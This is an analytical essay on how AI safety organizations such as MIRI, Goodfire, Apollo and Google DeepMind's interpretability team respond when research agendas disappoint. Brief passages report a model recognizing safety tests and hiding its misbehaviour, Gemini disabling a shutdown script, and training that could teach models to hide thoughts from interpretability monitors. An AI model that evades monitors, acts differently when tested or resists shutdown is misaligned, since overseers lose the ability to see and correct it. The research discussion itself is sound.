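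Closure is the hardest outcome to study because an organization that closes may leave nobody to explain what went wrong. The best public accounts come from organizations that survived, so these accounts probably make disappointment look easier to overcome than it usually is.

### MIRI's change from research to policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders started in 2000. In 2017 it made a new set of research directions its main focus. Its leaders hoped to find foundations for AI that would make a system's thinking transparent and would not rely on gradient descent, the method used to train today's neural networks. Developers could then have built advanced AI that people understood from the start.

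In December 2019, MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, said the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

Soares did not know why MIRI's research bet had failed. MIRI might have carried out the idea badly, the subject might have been too hard, or the theory might have been wrong. He stopped partly because the research was moving too slowly. He thought AI as capable as people might not be far off, and research that came too late would be no use even if its theory was sound. An organization with so little time can be right to give up a bet even when the theory behind it is correct.

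Some MIRI staff left because the organization was moving away from the work that suited them. Some tried to rescue the 2017 research, while others began new experiments to find a different direction for MIRI.

MIRI's funding did not fall at once. Donors gave about $6.4 million in 2020, more than two-thirds of it from Open Philanthropy. Most of that money arrived before MIRI announced the failure, so the total is weak evidence of how donors reacted. MIRI spent slightly over $7.4 million that year and expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021. It held no formal fundraiser that winter because it wanted to have firmer plans to show donors first.

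MIRI considered hosting a more diverse set of projects, committing to an entirely new approach, or reusing ideas from the failed research in a different form. Its leaders were also pessimistic about most of the agendas already popular elsewhere, so joining one of those had little appeal. A multi-agenda organization could have moved people to projects it was already running, but MIRI first had to find a project its leaders believed in.

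*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), by chief executive Malo Bourgon, describes MIRI's search for a new strategy, which took more than two years. In 2021 and 2022, MIRI looked for better plans, supported its older research on a smaller scale and debated strategy with other groups. In 2023 it turned to policy and communications. Its main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, and research was likely to have a lower priority.

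New evidence had made technical work look less promising and policy work more promising. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some at MIRI had expected, which suggested that researchers had less time. The public and policymakers were also more willing to listen. An article by Yudkowsky was the most visited page on *TIME* magazine's website for a week, and Bourgon joined a US Senate forum on AI. Even so, Bourgon thought policy work was very unlikely to prevent disaster, and chose it because every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work.

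One MIRI member disagreed with the pivot, arguing in a note to the announcement that research was still MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. This person wanted technical work that would support regulation, such as safety standards based on reliable measurements. A commenter who welcomed the pivot wondered whether staff recruited for their technical knowledge could do policy and outreach. Another commenter expected MIRI to gain little political influence and to discourage people from technical research.

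MIRI is an imperfect example of a single-agenda organization because it had other theoretical programmes in 2020, including one on how to reason when none of the available hypotheses is exactly true. Some researchers therefore still had a reason for their work when the main project failed.

MIRI had also changed direction before. It began by trying to speed up the arrival of AI, turned to alignment around 2003, and later spent several years building a community of people concerned about human extinction. Bourgon writes that MIRI should just drop any old belief or strategy that turns out to be wrong. This may be harder for an organization like Timaeus, whose founders started it to apply one particular theory.

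### Redwood Research and Conjecture

Redwood Research reached a clear result much sooner. For its first large project, it tried to build a filter that would reject every story continuation in which someone got hurt. The researchers repeatedly searched for examples that fooled the filter and trained it on them. They hoped to make failures so rare that nobody could find one.

In its September 2022 review, Redwood wrote that it had fallen well short of this goal. Random sampling still found failures, and the extra training had not made them rarer. Redwood also said that its first report on the project had been too positive. It later made AI control its main agenda. The disappointing result was clear within about a year because anyone could check whether the filter had failed, whereas MIRI's leaders had to judge whether a new theory was developing fast enough.

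Conjecture, a London company, moved from several agendas towards one. It started in March 2022 with work on interpretability and on conceptual questions about alignment. In a retrospective that November, its leaders wrote that most of their efforts had not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem. Eight months is very little time for theoretical research, so the lack of progress could not show that any of the ideas were wrong.

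In February 2023, Conjecture proposed "cognitive emulation", which meant building AI that solves problems in human-like steps people can follow, and whose builders know the limits of its abilities in advance. Conjecture gave no experimental evidence that such a system could compete with ordinary language models. It was replacing several uncertain projects with a single bet that was also uncertain, but that its founders considered more central to the problem.

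Some of Conjecture's earlier work was useful elsewhere. Lee Sharkey and his colleagues there published an early report on sparse autoencoders in December 2022. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* cites the report as a source for its method, and Sharkey later joined Goodfire.

### Goodfire's changes of method

Goodfire still works on the same problem but has changed its methods. Its early product used sparse autoencoders to find features in the language model Llama 3, and users could strengthen or weaken those features to change the model's behavior.

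The features found by a sparse autoencoder had to capture most of what a model was doing to give a reliable picture of it. Bushnaq argued in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) that they did not. Researchers can test a sparse autoencoder by replacing the activity at one layer of a network with the autoencoder's reconstruction. Bushnaq estimated that the network would then usually predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind agreed that this seemed true, but guessed that the tool could still be useful.

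Goodfire released sparse autoencoders for two versions of Llama in January 2025. Later that year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave the method lower priority after poor results on practical tasks. Goodfire had similar problems. On the Latent Space podcast, Goodfire staff discussed why simple probes, of the kind FAR.AI uses, sometimes did better than sparse autoencoders at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal information.

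The company had by then begun to use other methods, and several of them overlapped.

| Period | Method | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 to early 2025 | Sparse autoencoders | A second model can separate the features mixed together in a network's activity |
| From 2025 | Parameter decomposition | A network's weights consist of simple parts, few of which matter at once |
| By early 2026 | Interpretability-guided training and internal monitors | Partial understanding is enough to detect or correct some behaviour |
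| Autumn 2026 | Direct study of neurons | Most neurons already have jobs that people can describe |

Parameter decomposition starts from a network's weights instead of its activity. Researchers write the weights W as a sum, W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₖ, and look for parts that are simple and specialized, so that on any one input they can remove most of them without changing the output much. The remaining parts should then show which mechanisms the network used. Bushnaq had criticized the tool behind Goodfire's first product and was now helping the company to find a replacement. In 2025, Bushnaq and two Goodfire colleagues published a version of the method and tested it on small artificial models.

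Goodfire also began to use interpretability during training. Developers usually reward or penalize a model for its answers, without knowing which internal changes will follow. In February 2026, Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* reported that the company had halved a language model's hallucinations by using signals from inside the model to guide training. This practical result did not require understanding the whole network.

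It is also risky, because if developers penalize a model whenever a detector finds a bad thought, the model may learn to have the same thought in a form the detector cannot see. The commentary *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* calls this "The Most Forbidden Technique", because it could destroy the developers' only view of what the model is doing. Goodfire's approach may be different, because it divides each training update into parts with recognizable meanings and applies only selected parts. The commentary leaves open whether this solves the problem. FAR.AI's experiments, in which lie detectors made some models honest and others evasive, suggest that the answer could depend on the details.

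Internal monitors are less ambitious than trying to understand networks. They check a model's internal activity during use and flag, for example, personal information. Latent Space lists the Japanese company Rakuten as a customer that uses Goodfire's methods in production. A monitor can be useful even if nobody knows why the signal it detects appears, so its success is weak evidence that networks can be understood.

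### The claim that neurons are already readable

In October 2026, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata questioned the assumption behind the company's first product. In an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that people can now understand most individual neurons in large models. He presented the essay's main idea as a working hypothesis.

Researchers had long thought that studying individual neurons was a poor way to understand a network, because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. If this was right, researchers would have to separate the concepts before studying the network, which sparse autoencoders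 were meant to do.

Cammarata helped establish this view at OpenAI, but he now thinks that he and others misread the evidence. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, he found that the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both share.

Cammarata also retrained the image network, InceptionV1, with design improvements that later researchers had developed for other reasons. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but he found that 99 to 100 percent were in the new version, which had the same size and training data. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones used neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, while the larger ones had separate neurons for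 particular kinds of car.

He reports a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. He considers the positive and negative directions of each neuron's activity separately, and estimates that about 90 percent of these directions have one main function and another 7 percent have two related functions. Researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 percent of neurons in a language model, even by its most generous measure.

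Cammarata thinks many of a neuron's apparently unrelated jobs have a common origin. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it had two unrelated jobs. Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on how weak a response the researcher counts and on what counts as one job, and he warns against treating them as precise.

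If he is right, sparse autoencoders were mostly an attempt to solve a problem that networks do not have. The investment firm Sequoia Capital had earlier written, in *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, that the team led by Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, had successfully disentangled superposition. Goodfire's work could therefore look successful both when people thought networks were tangled and when one of its own researchers argued that they were not.

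Goodfire published more systematic evidence in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each piece of text to a few of its many specialized groups of neurons, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in the chosen experts, the model's error in predicting text rose by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of what individual neurons did, and the researchers tested whether another model could use the descriptions.

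Given a description of a neuron, the second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This is fairly easy because random passages are usually about something else. In a harder test, the second model used the description to imitate a neuron word by word. When the neuron was strongly active, the imitation repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from switching it off. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

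Other researchers soon tested parts of the claim. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, studied what neurons add to a model's output. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. This supports Goodfire's view, but they also found that changing a single fact usually meant changing many neurons.

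The result from switching off weak activations is less impressive when researchers include more of the network. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and allowed each the same 2.9 percent rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the number it had to keep for each token, a word or part of a word, rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Anyone who wants to follow the computation has to understand those neurons together, so larger models are harder to follow even if each neuron is easy to describe.

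The model that Goodfire tested also has a shared expert, which is always active and was left untouched by Tigges and colleagues. When inneratom-ai included it in the count, Goodfire's procedure kept about 18 percent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 percent. Ranking the neurons differently reduced this to 12 percent. That is still a small share, but nobody has yet published an independent check of Cammarata's 90 percent estimate, which inneratom-ai plans to test next.

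The choice of test texts also matters, because a description that works on ordinary text could fail on the inputs that safety researchers worry about. testingthewaters argued that interpretability is most useful if it can predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, and suggested trying the method on nonsense, newly invented patterns and malicious prompts.

### What the critics dispute

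Three well-known researchers, including Christopher Potts of Stanford University and Jacob Hilton of ARC, objected to the conclusions that people drew from Cammarata's essay. Potts said the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

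Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but thought it didn't greatly change the outlook for interpretability. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) also reports that he thinks Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far.

Potts wrote before Goodfire published its technical results, which answer part of his complaint. They show that descriptions of neurons can yield successful predictions, at least in one model and when the neurons are strongly active, but not that people can combine thousands of descriptions into an explanation of a decision.

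Hilton's 0.01 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent can therefore both be reasonable, because Cammarata counts the neurons whose function someone can describe, while Hilton estimates how much of the whole computation people understand. A mechanic could know the purpose of nearly every part in an engine and still be unable to predict when the engine will fail. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter.

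Everyone in this dispute has a professional interest in it. Goodfire sells interpretability. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during OpenAI's talks with the company. ARC is developing explanations that only an algorithm can use, and its plan would be less necessary if people could read networks directly. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. These interests are a reason to give more weight to tests that people outside these organizations can repeat, though they don't show that anyone is wrong.

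### Whether Goodfire's bet can fail

Goodfire's history can be read favourably. The company stopped relying on sparse autoencoders when better evidence arrived, hired people who had criticized them, and let a researcher publicly dispute an idea its first product depended on. Its staff did not have to find new jobs with each change. Goodfire raised $150 million in February 2026, in the middle of these changes, so investors did not treat the trouble with sparse autoencoders as the failure of the company's bet.

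A less favourable interpretation is that no result would count as a failure. Goodfire's methods have relied on conflicting ideas about how networks store concepts, yet its leaders remained confident in interpretability. In February 2026, the company wrote that its conviction had only grown stronger. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, which Ho published in July 2025, based its case for interpretability on the failures of ordinary testing. Its first example was an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI noticed the flattery only after people complained. The example shows why understanding networks would be valuable, but it isn't evidence that anyone can achieve it.

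Confidence in a broad bet can fall slowly even when each attempt fails. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that large networks are understandable enough to make AI safer. If they are, each new method has a 20% chance of working, and if they aren't, no method can work. After one method fails, the person's estimate should fall to about 44%. After three failures it should be 34%, and after ten about 10%. If each method takes a year to test, an honest organization could keep going for a decade before its own evidence became overwhelming.

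A narrow bet can have a more decisive test. If a true hypothesis would pass an experiment 80% of the time and a false one would never pass, a single failure should reduce confidence from 50% to 17%. ARC's comparison with random sampling is closer to such a test than Goodfire's work is, although ARC could also respond to a failure by changing its algorithm.

Goodfire need not adopt a narrower bet just to make failure visible, because a toolkit that produces useful results along the way may be worth funding even if the larger hope is uncertain. In the discussion *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant suggested that a research approach should have either an empirical test, such as improving performance on a useful task, or a clear argument for why it will eventually help. Goodfire can meet the first requirement with its work on hallucinations and monitors.

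The test is informative only if it compares these tools with methods that require less understanding. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports such comparisons for neurons chosen by what made them fire and what they contributed to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, and helped an auditor find behaviour that someone had hidden in a model during training.

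These results are mixed, and the neurons had the advantage of needing no labelled examples. That could matter most when nobody has yet seen the behaviour they want to detect. Goodfire could make detecting such behaviour a condition for success, for instance by predicting that within two years its methods would find serious problems in new models that trained classifiers and ordinary testing both missed. If its methods repeatedly found nothing extra, the company would have evidence against the whole approach rather than one tool.

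Goodfire's record so far is good evidence that a company can survive the failure of a method, but much weaker evidence that the company could recognize the failure of its bet, because that would mean accepting that no other method was worth trying.

### Drug companies with only one product

Drug development offers a larger sample of organizations that had to decide whether to abandon a disappointing project. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) studied 235 cancer drug candidates that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002, all sponsored by public companies. It compared large, established companies with smaller ones that had not yet successfully developed a drug.

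Clinical trials usually have three main phases. Phase I mainly tests whether a drug is safe enough to study further, Phase II looks for signs that it works, and Phase III tests it on many more patients. The smaller companies were more likely to move a candidate from Phase I to Phase II. But their Phase II results were much less promising, and those candidates were less likely to reach Phase III or receive approval from the US Food and Drug Administration.

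Guedj and Scharfstein think managers of companies with one product were reluctant to abandon their only viable drug candidate, even when shareholders could have invested their money better elsewhere, because the company might have no reason to exist without it. Managers with several drugs in development could stop one and move its budget to another. The pattern was stronger among small companies with large cash reserves, which fits this explanation because they could afford to continue for longer.

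Reluctance could produce these results even if both kinds of company started with equally good drugs. Suppose each kind has 100 candidates, of which 30 would eventually work. The established companies advance 50 to Phase II, including 27 of the 30, so 54% succeed. The small companies advance 80, including 29 of the 30, so 36% succeed.

In this example, the small companies ran 30 more trials than the established companies and found two working drugs that the established companies missed, so their extra trials weren't all wasted, even though their success rate was lower. Whether the extra trials were worthwhile depends on the price of a trial and the value of a new drug. If a missed AI safety method could have prevented a catastrophe, some extra persistence may be worthwhile. But the same argument could justify continuing almost any project, so an organization also has to consider what else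 its researchers could do with the time.

Guedj and Scharfstein's results have other possible explanations. Established companies differed from small ones in age, size and experience as well as in number of products, and they may have been better at choosing candidates or running trials. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, a 2009 study of more than 3,000 drug projects, points out that companies choose which compounds to test partly for commercial reasons, such as expected profit. A large company might therefore drop a drug that works because its market is too small, and the drugs it tests would not fairly represent its scientific ability.

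The parallel with AI safety is looser still. Drug companies face a regulator and a fixed sequence of trials, so outsiders eventually learn whether a candidate worked. ARC and Goodfire mostly choose their own tests, and a theory can look promising for years without facing a test comparable to a Phase II trial. Reluctance to abandon a disappointing bet could therefore be a bigger problem in AI safety, because managers have more room to reinterpret a bad result.

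However, managers of a non-profit may care more about its mission than about keeping it open. MIRI's leaders gave up their main research when they had enough money to continue it, the opposite of what Guedj and Scharfstein's explanation predicts. They could also keep their positions while MIRI looked for a new plan, so they had less to lose by abandoning the research than the managers of a company with one drug would have.

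Goodfire resembles the small drug companies in that it would have little to sell if interpretability failed. But it can reuse its engineers, computers and customers for a new method, whereas a drug company usually cannot turn a failed compound into a different one. Goodfire would therefore probably try many methods before it considered leaving interpretability.

### When closing would be better

A defender of single-agenda organizations can accept that managers are reluctant to abandon a disappointing agenda and still prefer such organizations, because closing one frees all its researchers at once. Suppose ten researchers have an agenda that no longer looks promising. Spending two years trying to save it would use 20 person-years, whereas closing the organization would use five if each researcher took six months to find other useful work. Even if half of them left AI safety for good, the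 others could start on better agendas a year and a half earlier.

When an agenda disappoints, a multi-agenda organization might move its researchers to another project within weeks, but only if it has a good one that needs their skills. It might also keep a weak team out of loyalty, or give the researchers work that makes little difference. If a single-agenda organization closes, each researcher can choose among all the organizations in the field, and employers who never defended the old agenda will judge them.

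Some evidence suggests that people do find useful work elsewhere. Buck Shlegeris worked at MIRI and now leads Redwood Research. Sharkey left Conjecture to help found Apollo Research, then joined Goodfire. But these are prominent researchers with unusually good prospects, and neither moved because an organization had closed. Nobody has published a comparable history of junior staff who lost their jobs when an agenda failed.

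An organization can lose less when it closes by publishing what it has learned before the team separates. Researchers elsewhere can then avoid the same mistake, or notice that only the execution was poor and try the idea again. MIRI kept most of its 2017 research private, so when Soares said it had largely failed, other groups could not check which parts were wrong.

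## Whether multi-agenda organizations move people and money between agendas

The main promise of a multi-agenda organization is that it will move researchers off an agenda that disappoints. This requires someone in charge to notice that an agenda is failing and take people or money away from it, often against the wishes of whoever leads it. Companies with several divisions face the same difficulty, and economists have studied for decades how well they handle it.

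### Two theories of internal budgets

Stein argued in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (1997) that a company's headquarters, unlike a bank, can take money from one project and give it to another, which he called "winner-picking". This can make a company more valuable even when headquarters can't raise extra money, because the same budget achieves more in better projects.

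*The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (Scharfstein and Stein, 2000) summarizes the argument that even a chief executive who mainly wants a big empire will prefer a valuable empire to a worthless one of the same size, so any money she moves should go to better projects. Similarly, a research director who cares mostly about prestige would want her staff to work on the agendas most likely to succeed.

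Stein also concluded that headquarters may sometimes do this better when it oversees a small, focused set of projects. One plausible reason is that similar projects are easier to compare. A research director could probably rank two interpretability projects more reliably than she could rank a mathematical theory against a test for dangerous capabilities. But the agendas in a portfolio have to be different enough to fail separately, which may make them harder to compare.

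Scharfstein and Stein wanted to explain why many companies seemed to do the opposite of picking winners. Many observers believed that strong divisions subsidized weak ones. Diversified companies also tended to trade for less than comparable groups of specialized ones, although a then-recent paper had challenged some of the evidence.

In their model, each division's manager can spend time on productive work or on becoming more attractive to other employers, for example by accepting needless speaking engagements. The manager stays only if

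w + γθk(I) ≥ g(r).

Here w is any extra pay. The division's output is θk(I), where θ is its productivity and k(I) grows with I, the investment it receives. The manager personally enjoys a small share, γ, of that output. On the right, g(r) is the value of the manager's best outside offer, which increases with r, the time the manager spends attracting one.

The manager of a weak division gets less out of running it, and gives up less by neglecting productive work. As an invented example, suppose two managers each have an outside offer worth 10. Running the strong division is worth 12 to its manager, who will stay without being offered anything more. Running the weak one is worth only 6, so its manager needs another 4 to stay.

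The chief executive could pay the difference in cash, but in the model she prefers to give the weak division a bigger investment budget, because she personally bears only a small part of the resulting loss. The weak division then receives more than it should, at the expense of the company's investors. Scharfstein and Stein expect this to be worst when divisions differ greatly in strength and the chief executive has weak financial incentives.

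AI safety non-profits may meet both conditions, since their directors own no shares and one agenda may be going well while another has stalled. A director who can't match a company's salary might offer the leader of the stalled agenda two more researchers instead. But a director who cares a lot about the organization's mission has a stronger reason not to make that offer than the chief executive in the model does.

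Moving resources can do harm even when headquarters always chooses correctly. Brusco and Panunzi, in *Reallocation of Corporate Resources and Managerial Incentives in Internal Capital Markets*, show that managers who value the funds they control may work less hard if they expect to lose them. For instance, a research leader might spend less time training new staff if headquarters could move them to another agenda at any time. An organization might therefore do better to promise each agenda its staff and money for a fixed period and review it at the end.

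If research directors behave as Stein expects, a failing agenda should shrink and its people should move to other agendas in the same organization. If they behave as Scharfstein and Stein expect, the failing agenda should keep its budget. A director could also refuse to do what it takes to keep a team and let the team leave.

### What a year's delay costs

If an organization is slow to act after an agenda fails, its researchers have less time for useful work. In a hypothetical case, ten researchers learn that their agenda has failed, and they have three years left in which new work could still be useful. They are 70% as productive on a new agenda as they were on the old one. Any time they spend waiting or looking for jobs comes out of the three years.

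| What happens | Time lost | Effective researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| The organization transfers them at once | None | 21 |
| The organization closes at once, and they regroup elsewhere | 9 months | 15.75 |
| A broad organization protects the agenda for a year, then transfers them | 12 months | 14 |
| A narrow organization denies the failure for a year, then closes | 21 months | 8.75 |

The first figure is 10 × 3 × 0.7, and the others replace the three years with the time remaining. An internal transfer avoids nine months of regrouping, which saves 5.25 researcher-years. A director who protects a weak agenda for more than nine months loses that advantage, and the researchers would have achieved more in a single-agenda organization that closed immediately.

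Recognizing failure promptly can therefore matter more than whether an organization is narrow or broad. If both kinds hesitate for a year, the broad one still does better. Narrow organizations may also hesitate for longer, as Guedj and Scharfstein's study of drug companies suggests.

The comparison depends heavily on where the researchers go. If those who looked for their own jobs were more than 93% as productive as before, closing at once would yield more than even an immediate transfer. If a third of them left AI safety, closing would yield only 10.5 researcher-years. The example also assumes that the agenda has failed, which organizations seldom know at the time.

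### ARC's evaluation team

ARC's former evaluation team, ARC Evals, was a small group led by Beth Barnes. It focused on autonomous replication, a model's ability to run on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself.

ARC Evals gave a model a task, such as installing a language model on a server, and repeatedly asked for its next action. Researchers carried out the safe actions and simulated the others. If the model tried to send an email, for example, a researcher received it and replied. This work required practical engineering and good relations with AI companies, while ARC's other staff were trying to develop a mathematical theory. Christiano advised the team, but it described itself as "largely siloed from ARC's other work".

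In September 2023 the team announced that it would leave ARC, and in December it took the name METR. METR describes the separation as the end of an "incubation period". By that account, ARC was hosting a new project temporarily rather than trying to balance two permanent agendas. Neither agenda had failed, so the split doesn't show what ARC would have done if one had.

The two groups have since grown very differently. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, for projects that include tracking AI systems' ability to improve themselves and investigating AI incidents. Arb Research estimated that 1 to 10 people worked on ARC's agenda in 2025. If the teams had stayed together, ARC's leaders would have had to decide whether to spend some of METR's money on theory, and donors who wanted evaluations might have objected.

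The split also means that ARC can't transfer its theorists to an evaluation team if, for example, Christiano concludes in 2027 that explanations are too hard to find. But ARC probably lost little, because the teams had worked separately even when they shared an organization, and few theorists would have learned to run evaluations.

### Apollo Research's interpretability team

Apollo Research is a better test, because it intended its two technical agendas to support each other. When Apollo launched in 2023 with a team of eight, it planned to detect deception both by testing how models behave and by studying their internal workings (interpretability). It expected that sufficiently capable models would fool every behavioural test, so evaluators would eventually have to look inside them. Interpretability wasn't yet good enough for the most advanced models, so Apollo kept the two kinds of work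 separate and hoped to combine them later.

Apollo also wanted to run larger interpretability experiments and "fail fast", so that it could soon decide whether to expand the work or stop it.

Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) reported encouraging results on small artificial models from parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simple parts. Apollo had also tried detecting deception with probes, and thought they could be one safeguard among several, though they weren't reliable enough alone.

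In the same update, Apollo said it would like to start more kinds of interpretability projects and enlarge the team. It argued that most interpretability research followed the same directions as the leading AI companies, and that the field needed an independent organization whose work was less correlated with theirs. Apollo wanted to become that organization but was still looking for a large funder. It had enough money for about nine months, and its leaders were spending a lot of time on fundraising.

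The expansion didn't happen. Lee Sharkey, who co-founded Apollo and led its interpretability work, had recently left by the time of AXRP's early June 2025 podcast interview, *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*.

Sharkey explained the move in The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*. Apollo had decided to "double down on the evals side of things", which left his team "a bit in the lurch", though he says everyone agreed it was the right step. He, Dan Braun and Lucius Bushnaq went to Goodfire to continue the same research. Sharkey had earlier introduced two of Goodfire's founders to each other. He agreed with the interviewer that the company's $50 million in new funding was an attraction.

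The research seems to have continued with little interruption. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), a paper from Goodfire, introduced a new version of the method because the earlier one needed too much computing power and worked only with carefully chosen settings. Bushnaq and Braun had done most of their work on it at Apollo. Stefan Heimersheim, another member of Apollo's interpretability staff, later worked at FAR.AI. He stayed there until February 2026 and is now at Google DeepMind, according to his FAR.AI profile.

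Apollo's later announcements don't explain why it gave up interpretability. In January, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation because demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a non-profit. It was also setting up a product team. The announcement doesn't mention interpretability, and neither does *Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026), which describes work on scheming, monitoring and governance.

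The public reason therefore comes from Sharkey, who was still somewhat involved with Apollo and may have wanted to describe the separation kindly. His account is consistent with Apollo's finances in 2024, when it already earned some income from contracts with governments and AI companies, but its plans for interpretability depended on finding a donor.

Apollo chose between its agendas, as Stein would expect, but Sharkey doesn't suggest that it did so because interpretability had failed. His team didn't join the evaluators. Like the managers in Scharfstein and Stein's model, its members had a good outside offer, and Apollo might have had to promise them more staff and computing power to keep them. Apollo let them go, and the field probably lost less than nine months to regrouping because Goodfire wanted the same people for the same research.

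Apollo has since changed its priorities again. By May 2026 its main research question was whether and how scheming will arise in future models, and evaluations had become its "second priority". This time Apollo gave a scientific reason, which was that tests of current models can't show what the next generation will do. It is now studying whether models become harder to align as developers train them on longer tasks.

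This is closer to ordinary rebalancing. Apollo still needs evaluations to find behaviour worth explaining, so people who used to build tests can apply much of what they know. The update doesn't include the number of them who changed projects. But Apollo was prioritizing something else only about a year after it decided to concentrate on evaluations, so a decision to focus may not last long.

### Google DeepMind's interpretability team

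Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team replaced its main agenda and stayed at the company. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it judged largely by how accurately they could reconstruct a network's internal activity from a few features. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team admits it didn't know how to interpret this measure. Nobody could say how much error was acceptable, so a better score didn't show that the autoencoders had become more useful.

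The team then tried the method on a practical task, which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described in March 2025. They wanted to detect users' harmful requests, even when disguised with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. The final test included jailbreaks that were not in the detectors' training data. The researchers expected sparse autoencoders to do well because a detector that relied on a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn irrelevant patterns.

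Ordinary linear probes, which use all of the network's activity at one point, were almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used only one feature from a sparse autoencoder couldn't learn the training examples. A detector with about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probes on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

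The features also helped the researchers notice that harmful and harmless prompts in their data were formatted differently, so a detector could have told them apart by formatting instead of harmfulness. Smith and colleagues wrote that their results alone weren't enough to justify a pivot, but other groups had found that sparse autoencoders did poorly at removing knowledge from models and at steering their behaviour. The team stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders and turned to other subjects, such as how models differ before and after training and what happens inside models deliberately taught to deceive.

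This agenda lost resources because of evidence, and later research supports the decision. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs found only 7 to 9 percent of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data. A method could therefore do fairly well on the score that the team used as a guide in 2024 and still miss almost all the features it was supposed to find.

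By December 2025 the team had also given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) drew on Anthropic's work with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that had become better at recognizing safety tests and so appeared to stop misbehaving in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern linked to this recognition from the model's internal activity, it misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. They had calculated the pattern from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

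Google DeepMind's team now starts with a practical problem and tries the simplest method first. In one experiment, the model Gemini sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to prioritize the shutdown over the task, Gemini always complied, so they didn't need to look inside the network.

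The team says its skills "transfer well" to this kind of work. Interpretability researchers are used to coming up with several explanations for strange behaviour and designing experiments to distinguish them. The claim is plausible, but it is the team's own judgement, in an essay that encourages other researchers to make the same change, and the essay doesn't compare the team's productivity before and after.

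The team also says it could have learned much faster in 2024 if it had used practical tasks from the start. Its history may therefore be closer to the year's delay in the invented example than to the immediate transfer. It now tries to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is working. If an exploratory project reaches its time limit without a practical test, the team recommends extending it only once.

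Two weeks could be too short for some good ideas. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a project supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic that began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal before finding a pattern of internal activity that seemed to represent the character. Lindsey finds practical tasks useful for checking a final result, but not particularly helpful along the way.

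The pivot is also limited evidence about broad organizations. The team presents the decision to change course as its own, so the case doesn't show whether Google DeepMind's managers would move researchers from one safety team to another.

### The UK institute's new name

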